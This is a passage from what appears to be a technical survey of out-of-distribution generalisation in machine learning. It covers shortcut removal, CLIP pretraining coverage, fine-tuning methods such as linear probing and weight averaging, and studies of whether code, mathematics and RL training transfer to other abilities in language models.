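| Watermark | 3.12 | −0.35 | 3.12 | −0.35 |
| Background | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Both | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Covering only the watermark creates new errors on images where the background misleads, because the watermark had been helping to outweigh the background. Covering only the background is enough for the classifier to get every group right. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on individual groups.

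Networks trained on bird photographs with both background and watermark shortcuts behaved similarly. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading, from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, and covering both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%.

Errors in the automatic check are most harmful when coverage is partial. A false accept is an edit that changes the core feature, for example by replacing the bird, but keeps the old label. In the example above, the model can tolerate false accepts in up to 8% of the edited data if only the background is covered, and in up to 50% if both shortcuts are. In the bird experiment, a false-accept rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered. Alavi's original formula had predicted that the model would tolerate 10% in this case. After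 seeing the failure, Alavi derived a correction for the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, which lowers the predicted tolerance to 3%.

Alavi put eight shortcuts into pictures of cats and dogs and covered four of them. Accuracy then fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading, so removing some shortcuts had not taught the networks to avoid others. In the SpuriVerse experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning large pretrained models on some spurious correlations helped them handle others.

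Shortcuts are also harder to find when there are many of them. When Alavi changed one of the eight at a time, the network's answer rarely changed, because the other seven outweighed it. Searching for changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, but measuring changes in the network's confidence revealed all eight.

Alavi's full procedure, PEEL, repeatedly looks for edits that change the model's confidence, checks a sample of them and retrains the model. One version proposes the edits by analysing the model's mistakes. With exact tools for making the edits, it reached 93.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without using group labels, slightly above DFR's 92.2%. With edits made by an image generator, it reached only 80.0%, and on CelebA it did slightly worse than ERM. It usually identified the right shortcut, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed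 the type of background.

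## What broad pretraining contributes and how fine-tuning can lose it

Since 2021, many developers have trained image classifiers starting from models pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, rather than from scratch or from ImageNet-pretrained models. The web-pretrained models do much better on many OOD benchmarks, partly because the web data already contain images like those in the tests.

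### How CLIP learns from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with their accompanying text from the internet. One network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for a text. The similarity s of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

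Each training step takes N image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. For image i, the loss is

−ln( exp(c·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j, and c is a scale that the model also learns. The loss is low when an image is more similar to its own text than to the other N − 1 texts. CLIP averages it with the matching loss for texts, which compares each text with all N images. N was 32,768.

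The finished model can classify images without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. If c is 100, its maximum, and two captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the first gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%.

CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues also tested it on seven collections of new images, including sketches, artworks and video frames. Models trained on ImageNet are much less accurate on these collections than on ImageNet itself, and zero-shot CLIP reduced that gap by up to 75%. This looked like a large advance because no specialised training method had brought consistent gains on such tests.

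CLIP may have learned to recognise a lemon in any style, or its training data may have included so many drawings of lemons that drawings were not OOD for it. Radford and colleagues checked for copies of test images in the training data. The median overlap across 35 datasets was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 percentage points. But CLIP scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which resemble almost nothing in the training data. A logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues concede that they sidestep brittle generalisation by assuming that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", which they call naive.

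Later work also suggested that CLIP's robustness came from its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP models and ordinary classifiers trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Both were about equally robust, but far less so than OpenAI's CLIP, so learning from captions does not by itself explain that model's robustness. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage was mostly confined to naturally occurring shifts, and that it generally did no better than standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

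### Removing drawings from the training data

Even without copies of the test images, a training set can be contaminated by thousands of other sketches in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They started from about 200 million captioned web images in LAION, a public collection, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand. They classed images with fine surface texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, as renditions, and mixed cases as ambiguous.

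The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted were of the right kind. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, since several sets of "renditions" contained photographs and vice versa. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets.

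| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that scale alone would remove it. Much of the apparent generalisation to new styles was therefore in-distribution performance.

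The models generalised to some extent, since 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. That figure may be slightly too high, because a 2% error rate would leave about a million unsuitable images in the cleaned data. The result is also specific to style. On new collections of photographs, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness (accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts) as models trained on the full web data.

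### Styles without all their classes

The mixed dataset probably contained drawings of most objects in the tests, so it cannot show whether a model that has seen drawings of cats, but only photographs of dogs, will recognise a drawing of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled both the styles and the classes. They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and added images from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. They tested the models on sketches of one fixed group of classes, and the models had to choose among all DomainNet classes.

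| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

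Adding a variety of other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, although none was the tested style. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show certain classes, a model can learn that any sketch belongs to one of them. Sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers could not mislead the model this way, and they did help. But these sketches came from a different collection, so the overlap in classes may not be the only reason for the difference.

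Another DomainNet style, "quickdraw", consists of very crude line drawings. The model recognised 50.7% of quickdraw images from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. Removing the names of styles from the captions did not help. Quickdraw images shared fewer of the network's intermediate features with other styles, which may be why knowledge of a class did not carry over from photographs.

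### Gains that depend on pretraining

Better pretraining can also make a fine-tuning method look better than it is. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this on five DomainBed datasets. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar CLIP's embedding of each image was to its embedding of the correct label. They called images with a similarity between 0.21 and 0.4 well aligned and those between 0.15 and 0.21 poorly aligned. They left out images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and images above 0.4, where the label often appeared as text in the picture.

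They then fine-tuned the same pretrained model with different methods, each time holding out one environment for testing. MPA averages the model's weights over the course of training. MIRO keeps its features close to the pretrained ones. CLIPood mixes the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and also uses the text network during training.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 79.0% | 48.1% |
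| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MPA | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO and MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what models learned in pretraining. The best methods score within about six points of the last row on well-aligned images but almost 19 points below it on poorly aligned ones. Similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicted success less well than alignment did, so having similar images in the pretraining data does not guarantee that the model learned them.

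The conclusion is a little too strong. Poorly aligned images are harder for every model, including one trained on the test environment. CLIPood still beat ERM by ten points on them. Most of the remaining gap comes from the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. Without that dataset, CLIPood averages 66.4% on poorly aligned images, compared with 74.0% for a model whose training included the test environment.

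The table also shows that fine-tuning can do harm. On well-aligned images, ordinary fine-tuning with ERM was eight points worse than no fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains one way fine-tuning can lose what pretraining contributed. Developers usually put a new, untrained output layer on a pretrained network and train all layers together. While the output layer is still poor, its errors also change the layers below. These changes affect features that occur in the fine-tuning data but not other features, so the two sets no longer fit together.

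For example, suppose a model outputs v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ come from pretraining and v is the output layer. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model is correct once v = 1. In the fine-tuning data, x₁ is always 1 and x₂ is always 0.

1. Linear probing trains only the output layer. It finds v = 1, which is right for every input.
2. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes all three numbers. With squared loss and an error of e = 1 − vb₁, very small steps change them at the rates dv/dt = 2eb₁, db₁/dt = 2ev and db₂/dt = 0. The last rate is zero because x₂ is zero in every training example.
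3. These rates keep v² − b₁² at its initial value of −1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, which gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27.
4. The model is now right on the training data. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. If v had started at 2, it would output 1.82.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in two-layer linear networks with good enough pretrained features, full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on inputs outside the range of the training data. This holds at every point in training, so stopping early does not solve the problem. In tests on real networks, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy even when stopped at the point where that accuracy was highest, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

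### Training the output layer first

The theory suggests remedying this by training the output layer alone, then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the example, v would start fine-tuning at 1. The error would be zero, so b₁ would not change. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and from satellite images of North America to those of Africa and Europe.

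| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten shifts. In both, researchers had built the new test set to resemble the original closely. On one of these, a new version of CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing scored 82.7%.

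Measurements of the networks' features only partly support the theory. On one set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features about 20 times as far as the two-stage method did. But full fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images almost as far as those of ID images (0.0167 against 0.0188), whereas the linear theory predicts no movement in directions absent from the training data.

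The benefit of the two-stage method also varies. In Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, it beat ERM by less than one point on both kinds of images. An untrained output layer cannot be the only cause of the damage. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) used CLIP's own zero-shot classifier as the initial output layer, and full fine-tuning still lowered average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 73.4% to 68.6%.

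### Averaging the weights of two models

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, WiSE-FT. It fine-tunes the model in the usual way and then averages every weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of the two.

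| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the output layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both of its components on both measures. The reason is fairly clear if only the output layer has changed, because averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 8 for "lemon" and 2 for "ball", while the fine-tuned model gives it 3 and 5. The averages are 5.5 and 3.5, so the averaged model answers "lemon", as the more confident original model did. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was more confident on most shifted data, while the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

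This argument does not extend to averaging all layers, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a useless model. Averaging apparently works here because fine-tuning stays in a region where the models between the two endpoints are also accurate, but nobody has a full explanation.

Averaging also makes the choice of settings less risky. Models trained with two different learning rates differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data, so a developer with only ID data could not have told which learning rate was better. Setting α to 0.5 was close to optimal in most of the experiments and needs no OOD data.

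*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the method to language models after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems. Averaging the weights increased the share of competition mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning that started from an averaged model also reached higher single-attempt accuracy with less data.

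### Newer methods on more distant data

Methods that stay close to the pretrained weights work only as well as those weights do on the new data. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, which they ranked by how much the images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Performance after fine-tuning fell as the difference grew (correlation −0.76).

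CLIP-DCA gives the image network a second output that learns to describe an image's style. Training then removes correlations between this output and the one that identifies the object. Its developers generated 4,096 images in 512 styles to provide enough variety. They report clear gains over earlier robust fine-tuning methods on the most distant datasets and similar results on the others. Some of the gain may simply come from the extra styles, which widen the model's coverage.

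Son and colleagues also trained CLIP to forget the styles in DomainNet, to imitate a model that had never seen them. Existing fine-tuning methods did significantly worse when they started from this model. However, the procedure did not fully remove the styles, as accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell only from 57.9% to 45.5%. It also damaged other abilities, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 54.2% to 48.8%.

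### Coverage as a practical solution

One can reply to Mayilvahanan and colleagues that someone who needs to sort drawings has no reason to care whether a model extrapolated from photographs or learned from other drawings. Having drawings in the training data undermines a benchmark as evidence of extrapolation, but it does not make the model less useful on drawings.

Coverage also helps a model recognise classes in styles it hasn't seen them in. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, other styles and sketches of unrelated classes together raised accuracy from 19.5% to 36.9%, although the training data contained no sketches of the tested classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Developers can therefore cover a new style with a modest number of examples if they know it will matter.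 Kumar and colleagues' theory also relies on coverage, because it assumes good pretrained features, which a model is more likely to have if pretraining included inputs like those it will meet later.

The reply is convincing for drawings, which are common on the web, but less so for data that are rare there. In Teterwak and colleagues' comparison on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, zero-shot CLIP scored 33.2% and the best fine-tuning method scored 58.5%, while a model whose training included the test location reached 92.4%. A developer with cameras in a new forest would still gain most from labelling some of the pictures from those cameras.

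## Whether code and mathematics in pretraining data improve other abilities

CLIP became better at recognising drawings largely by training on drawings. Developers of language models have hoped for transfer, in which training on one kind of data improves performance on a different kind of task. The best-known claim is that learning to program makes a language model better at reasoning in general. *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025), a survey, attributes the benefit to the structured patterns in code. A program states every step explicitly and in order, so a model that predicts programs well might also learn to follow other chains of steps. Developers have used more code in pretraining. Its share of the data rose from 4.5% for Meta's Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) in *To Code, or Not to Code?*.

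### The evidence that code helps

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python code. They compared it with two existing models trained only on text.

| Task | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
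| Chinese law | 27.0% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| School science | 45.9% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 35.5% | 36.1% |

The model trained with code beat the text-only model of the same size on all four tasks, but not by much. On logic, it answered the equivalent of 9 questions out of 22 correctly, and the text-only model 8. It was also trained on more data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, put the totals at about 42 billion tokens with code and 26.5 billion without, so more text might have helped just as much. The gain on analogies disappeared after fine-tuning on instructions, when a model trained with code in both stages scored 27.2% and one trained on text in both stages scored 30.5%.

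Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with 470 million parameters on the same amount of data, 200 billion tokens each, and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%. They report relative changes, so a 10% gain on a score of 50% would be five percentage points. With 25% code, the average score on their tests of reasoning in ordinary language was 3.4% higher than without code, the best result of any share. With 100% code, it was 18.3% lower than without code. Scores on factual questions fell by 3.4% with 25% code and by 31% with 75%.

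Training in two stages brought larger gains. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text did 8.8% better at reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Starting with an even mixture of code and text instead raised reasoning by 8.2% and factual knowledge by about 4%. Models with 2.8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. This is much better evidence than the comparison by Ma and colleagues, although part of the gain may come from the two-stage training rather than the code, since the text-only model was not trained in two stages.

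### Pure code and text mixed with code

The comparisons above treated code as a single kind of data. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) divided it into two categories. "Code" contains standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. "Code-NL" contains text mixed with code, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and web markup. For example, a page that explains compound interest and includes a short Python function would be Code-NL, while a file with only the function would be Code.

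The researchers assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, which also included mathematics, general web pages, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They trained one model on the full mixture, one without Code and one without mathematics. All three mixtures included Code-NL. Each run used the same number of tokens, so when the researchers removed a category, they scaled up the others in proportion. The models were almost certainly trained on only a sample of the corpus, because each run lasted 24,000 steps of 2,048 text sequences, and covering 10 trillion tokens would have required more than 200,000 tokens per sequence.

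The main models were mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The table shows how a model's score changed when its training included the data in the first column.

| Data included | Test | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Pure code | Average of mathematics tests | −14.4% |
| Pure code | GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% |
| Pure code | MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% |
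| Pure code | OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −47.2% |
| Pure code | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −2.4% |
| Mathematics | Codeforces (competitive programming) | +37.1% |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | +11.3% |
| Mathematics | CruxEval (predicting what a program does) | −17.3% |

The paper does not label these changes as relative, but they must be, because it reports a drop of 71.5% on another mathematics test, Minerva-Math, on which none of the models with published scores reached 20%. When scores are this low, a small absolute change can be a large relative one. For example, a fall from 10% to 5% is a relative loss of 50% but only five percentage points.

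Zhao and colleagues give the actual scores for four other models. Each pair in the next table shows the score with and then without one type of data, which is pure code in the first three columns and mathematics in the last. The first column averages the seven or eight mathematics tests listed for each model.

| Model | Mathematics average | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | CruxEval (mathematics removed) |
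|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 33.8% → 35.9% | 26.4% → 33.6% | 10.2% → 9.3% | 24.8% → 21.1% |
| 16 experts | 30.4% → 31.3% | 24.0% → 27.0% | 14.2% → 10.8% | 19.1% → 14.3% |
| Ordinary network, 5 billion | 42.5% → 43.9% | 38.0% → 45.4% | 15.6% → 12.9% | 35.9% → 34.9% |
| Ordinary network, 1 billion | 24.1% → 25.4% | 22.8% → 25.6% | 4.2% → 0.6% | 13.4% → 11.9% |

Removing pure code raised the mathematics average in every model by about one or two points. The paper's own averages, which may include further tests, rose by 1.3 to 5.0 points. Scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, also rose consistently. But the effects on OlympiadBench and CruxEval had the opposite sign from those in the main models in all four cases. The benefit of mathematics for competitive programming is also doubtful, since three of the four models did better on LiveCodeBench without mathematics in their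 training data. Zhao and colleagues write that their conclusions hold across model types and sizes, which is true of the average effect of code on mathematics but not of several striking individual results.

Pretraining on pure code also seems to leave models with less knowledge. Without it, the four models scored 2.4 to 7.8 points higher on hard school science questions and 1.5 to 3.8 points higher on a set of Chinese examination questions. But they lost far more in programming. For example, the 32-expert model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, fell from 47.0% to 17.7%.

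### What fills the gap

When the training budget is fixed, removing one kind of data means adding more of the others. Suppose a training mixture has 100 billion tokens, including 20 billion of code. Researchers can remove the code and scale up the rest, as Zhao and colleagues did, or train on only the remaining 80 billion tokens.

| Mixture (billions of tokens) | Code | Mixed text | Mathematics | Other text | Total |
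|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With code | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Without code, same budget | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 100 |
| Without code, smaller budget | 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80 |

The model in the second row is trained on no code, but also on 25% more mathematics than the first. Suppose that removing the code lowers the score on a mathematics test by one point and the additional data raise it by three. The model without code then scores two points higher, even though code was useful. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment measures the value of code relative to whatever replaces it. This is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget, but it cannot show that code itself harms mathematical reasoning.

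Comparing the first and third rows avoids replacing text with code but changes the total amount of training. Petty and colleagues therefore ran both designs with models of 374 million parameters. In the "competitive" design, code replaced part of 132 billion tokens of web text. In the "additive" design, they kept all the text and added as much as 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained models on equally large datasets of text alone, to separate the effect of code from that of more data.

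In both designs, more code improved arithmetic and the translation of English sentences into logical formulas. On the harder sentences in one translation test, the fitted trend in the additive design rose by 16.5 points per 100% of code. But more code also lowered scores on some tests of grammar, word meaning and general knowledge in both designs. Having less text cannot explain the losses in the additive design. The models may have had to divide their limited capacity between code and language, or the code may have weakened what they learned from the text.

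In the competitive design used by Petty and colleagues, arithmetic improved until code made up 40% to 50% of the data. The code replaced general web text, which contains little mathematics, whereas Zhao and colleagues used it to replace data from a mixture with a dedicated mathematics section. This difference could easily explain why the results seem to conflict, since code may improve arithmetic more than web text does but help with competition problems less than mathematics data does.

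### Worked reasoning as the active ingredient

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from the explanations around it. For example, a page on compound interest might contain ten lines of Python, along with ordinary language that states a problem, breaks it into steps and checks the result. Researchers who count the whole page as code will find that code improves reasoning, even if the Python contributes nothing.

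The data of Aryabumi and colleagues are consistent with this. Their code included markup such as HTML and Markdown, and their text-only baseline excluded everything from GitHub and from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. In a separate experiment with models trained only on code, replacing 15% of the code with notebooks, GitHub discussions and StackExchange pages raised reasoning scores by a relative 6.3%. However, any ordinary language might help a model otherwise trained only on code. Replacing 10% of the code with high-quality synthetic Python problems raised the scores by more, 9%, which is hard to explain if programs are useless for reasoning. The problem statements may have helped, but the quality of the code could also matter.

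Zhao and colleagues tested their idea within the mathematics data. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary text, and then used it to find mathematical texts laid out like code, with indented steps and explicit subgoals. They call such texts "cognitive scaffolds". Replacing part of the mathematics data with them, without increasing its total, changed scores as follows, again in relative terms:

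- The mathematics average rose by 17.6%, and MATH by 23.2%.
- GSM8K, with its easier problems, fell by 6.3%.
- Programming scores fell by about 1%.

This supports the idea that worked reasoning helps with difficult problems. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of removing code, because it kept the amounts of code and mathematics the same. But differences in length or general quality could account for some of the gain. The selected texts averaged 2,821 in length, compared with 531 for the MATH collection. They were also mathematical, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about text mixed with code.

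Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, found a similar benefit from worked solutions, up to a point. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of mathematical data, varying the share of worked solutions, and measured how well the models predicted the solutions to GSM8K problems. The loss was 1.785 with web text alone, 1.608 with 20% worked solutions and 7.513 with worked solutions alone. The solutions totalled only 277 million tokens, so training on them alone repeated each one about 36 times, and the model overfitted. Part of the improvement at 20% may come from learning the format of a solution, since the researchers measured how well the models predicted the text, not how often they answered correctly.

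### Structure without explanations

Two other experiments suggest that structure can help even without any explanation. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) began training with sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no facts and no ordinary language. When these sequences made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the data, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters were better at learning language, code and mathematics later. So few sequences replace almost none of the other data, so the improvement is unlikely to come from what they replaced. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), brief early training on an abstract memory task helped small models answer questions that require combining several facts. Real programs might have a similar effect, but both experiments used artificial sequences at the very start of training.

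*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared nine mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code, using models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters. Mixtures with more code did worse on HellaSwag, with a correlation of about −0.8 or stronger at both sizes. Some other tests showed positive correlations, such as 0.51 for questions about social situations in the larger models, but with nine mixtures a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. As the share of code rose by 20 points, the share of curated sources such as Wikipedia also rose by 20 and that of web text fell by 40, so this too is a substitution experiment, in which both code and curated text replaced web text.

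### How far the studies conflict

Differences in the tasks and in the definitions of code explain much of the disagreement. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Aryabumi and colleagues included mathematics in their main reasoning tests, and mathematics is where Zhao and colleagues found the largest drop in performance. On factual knowledge, Aryabumi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues agree that code is a poor substitute for text when the training budget is fixed.

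The two studies do differ on everyday reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues found a gain of 3.4% from a moderate share of code, while Zhao and colleagues found losses of about 2%. Their baselines may explain the difference. Aryabumi and colleagues added code to text from which they had removed the main sources of code and discussion about it, while Zhao and colleagues added pure code to a corpus that already contained plenty of text mixed with code. The first code a model sees may help more than later code. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) offers some support for this. Adding Python to a web collection filtered to exclude code greatly improved performance on a test of keeping track of people and objects, but the gains were less clear with a collection that already contained some code.

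Zhao and colleagues never removed the mixed text (Code-NL), so they have not shown that it caused the earlier gains. A direct test would be to train four models with the same budget: one with pure code and mixed text, one with only pure code, one with only mixed text and one with neither. If their explanation is right, adding mixed text should improve reasoning whether or not pure code is present, and adding pure code should have little effect with or without mixed text.

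## How far reinforcement learning on mathematics or code transfers

Transfer is easier to study in RL with verifiable rewards than in pretraining, because researchers can test a model, train it further on one domain and test it again, without removing other data to make room for that domain. Most of these experiments use GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above average.

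Automatic checks are much harder to write for law or medicine than for mathematics or code, so developers would gain a lot if training a model on mathematics also made it better at law and medicine.

### Training on one domain and testing on others

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with the most domains. It introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models, which have had only pretraining, on 3,000 problems from each domain separately and on all 18,000 together.

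Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained a small model on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or a mixture of other subjects, and tested it on subjects that included law, medicine and finance. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, compared a base model with its instruct version, which is also fine-tuned to follow instructions. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, wrote more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, and trained a model on one category of problem at a time.

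| Study | Starting model | RL on | Gains elsewhere | Losses or missing gains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, base | Each of six domains | Mathematics, code and science | Little gain in logic, simulation or tables |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Mathematics | Code | All tests outside mathematics: −1.8 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B, instruct | Mathematics | All tests outside mathematics: +1.4 points | |
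| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Mathematics | Puzzles: 9% → 24% | Coding: 67% → 61% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | Mathematics | Puzzles: 21% → 27% | Coding: 73% → 66% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Code | Zebra puzzles: 0% → 31% | MATH500: 56% → 51% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | Code | MATH500: 69% → 72% | Number game: 24% → 23% |
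| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | Algorithms | Algebra: 24% → 53% | |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | Algebra | Arithmetic: 30% → 46% | Abstract grid puzzles: 6% → 4% |

Transfer clearly happens, but it can help or hurt performance. Mathematics training improved coding in Hu and colleagues' small model but lowered the average coding score of both models in Li, Pan and colleagues' study.

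Some of these changes probably affect the form of an answer more than the reasoning behind it. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. The base model of Li, Pan and colleagues solved 0.3% of these puzzles before RL, 21% after RL on mathematics and 31% after RL on code. The instruct version solved 31.5% before RL, and neither kind of training changed that by more than two percentage points. The base model could therefore probably solve many of these puzzles from the start but failed to give its answers in the required form.

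Answer formatting can also cause losses. After mathematics training, the base model's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so a real loss of coding ability should have lowered both scores. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the base model trained on code often formatted its answers to other tasks inconsistently, so the checker could not read them.

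The base model's coding performance fell more when its training data was narrower. Its coding average fell from 67% to 30% after training only on a number game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, but only to 64% after training on a mixture of the game and ordinary mathematics problems.

Hu and colleagues conclude that RL gains do not generalise to arbitrary new domains. Their results are a little more favourable, because the Llama model made a small but statistically significant gain outside mathematics. They stress that in both models the gain in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about five points, but a user would care more about whether the other scores rose or fell.

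They also compared 18 released models with the versions developers had trained them from. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains used for RL and fell by an average of 3.2 points elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 did worse outside their training domains. Three models that lost 23 to 28 points account for the average loss, since the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points. The developers had used different data and methods, often mixing several domains, so this survey cannot isolate the effect of any one domain.

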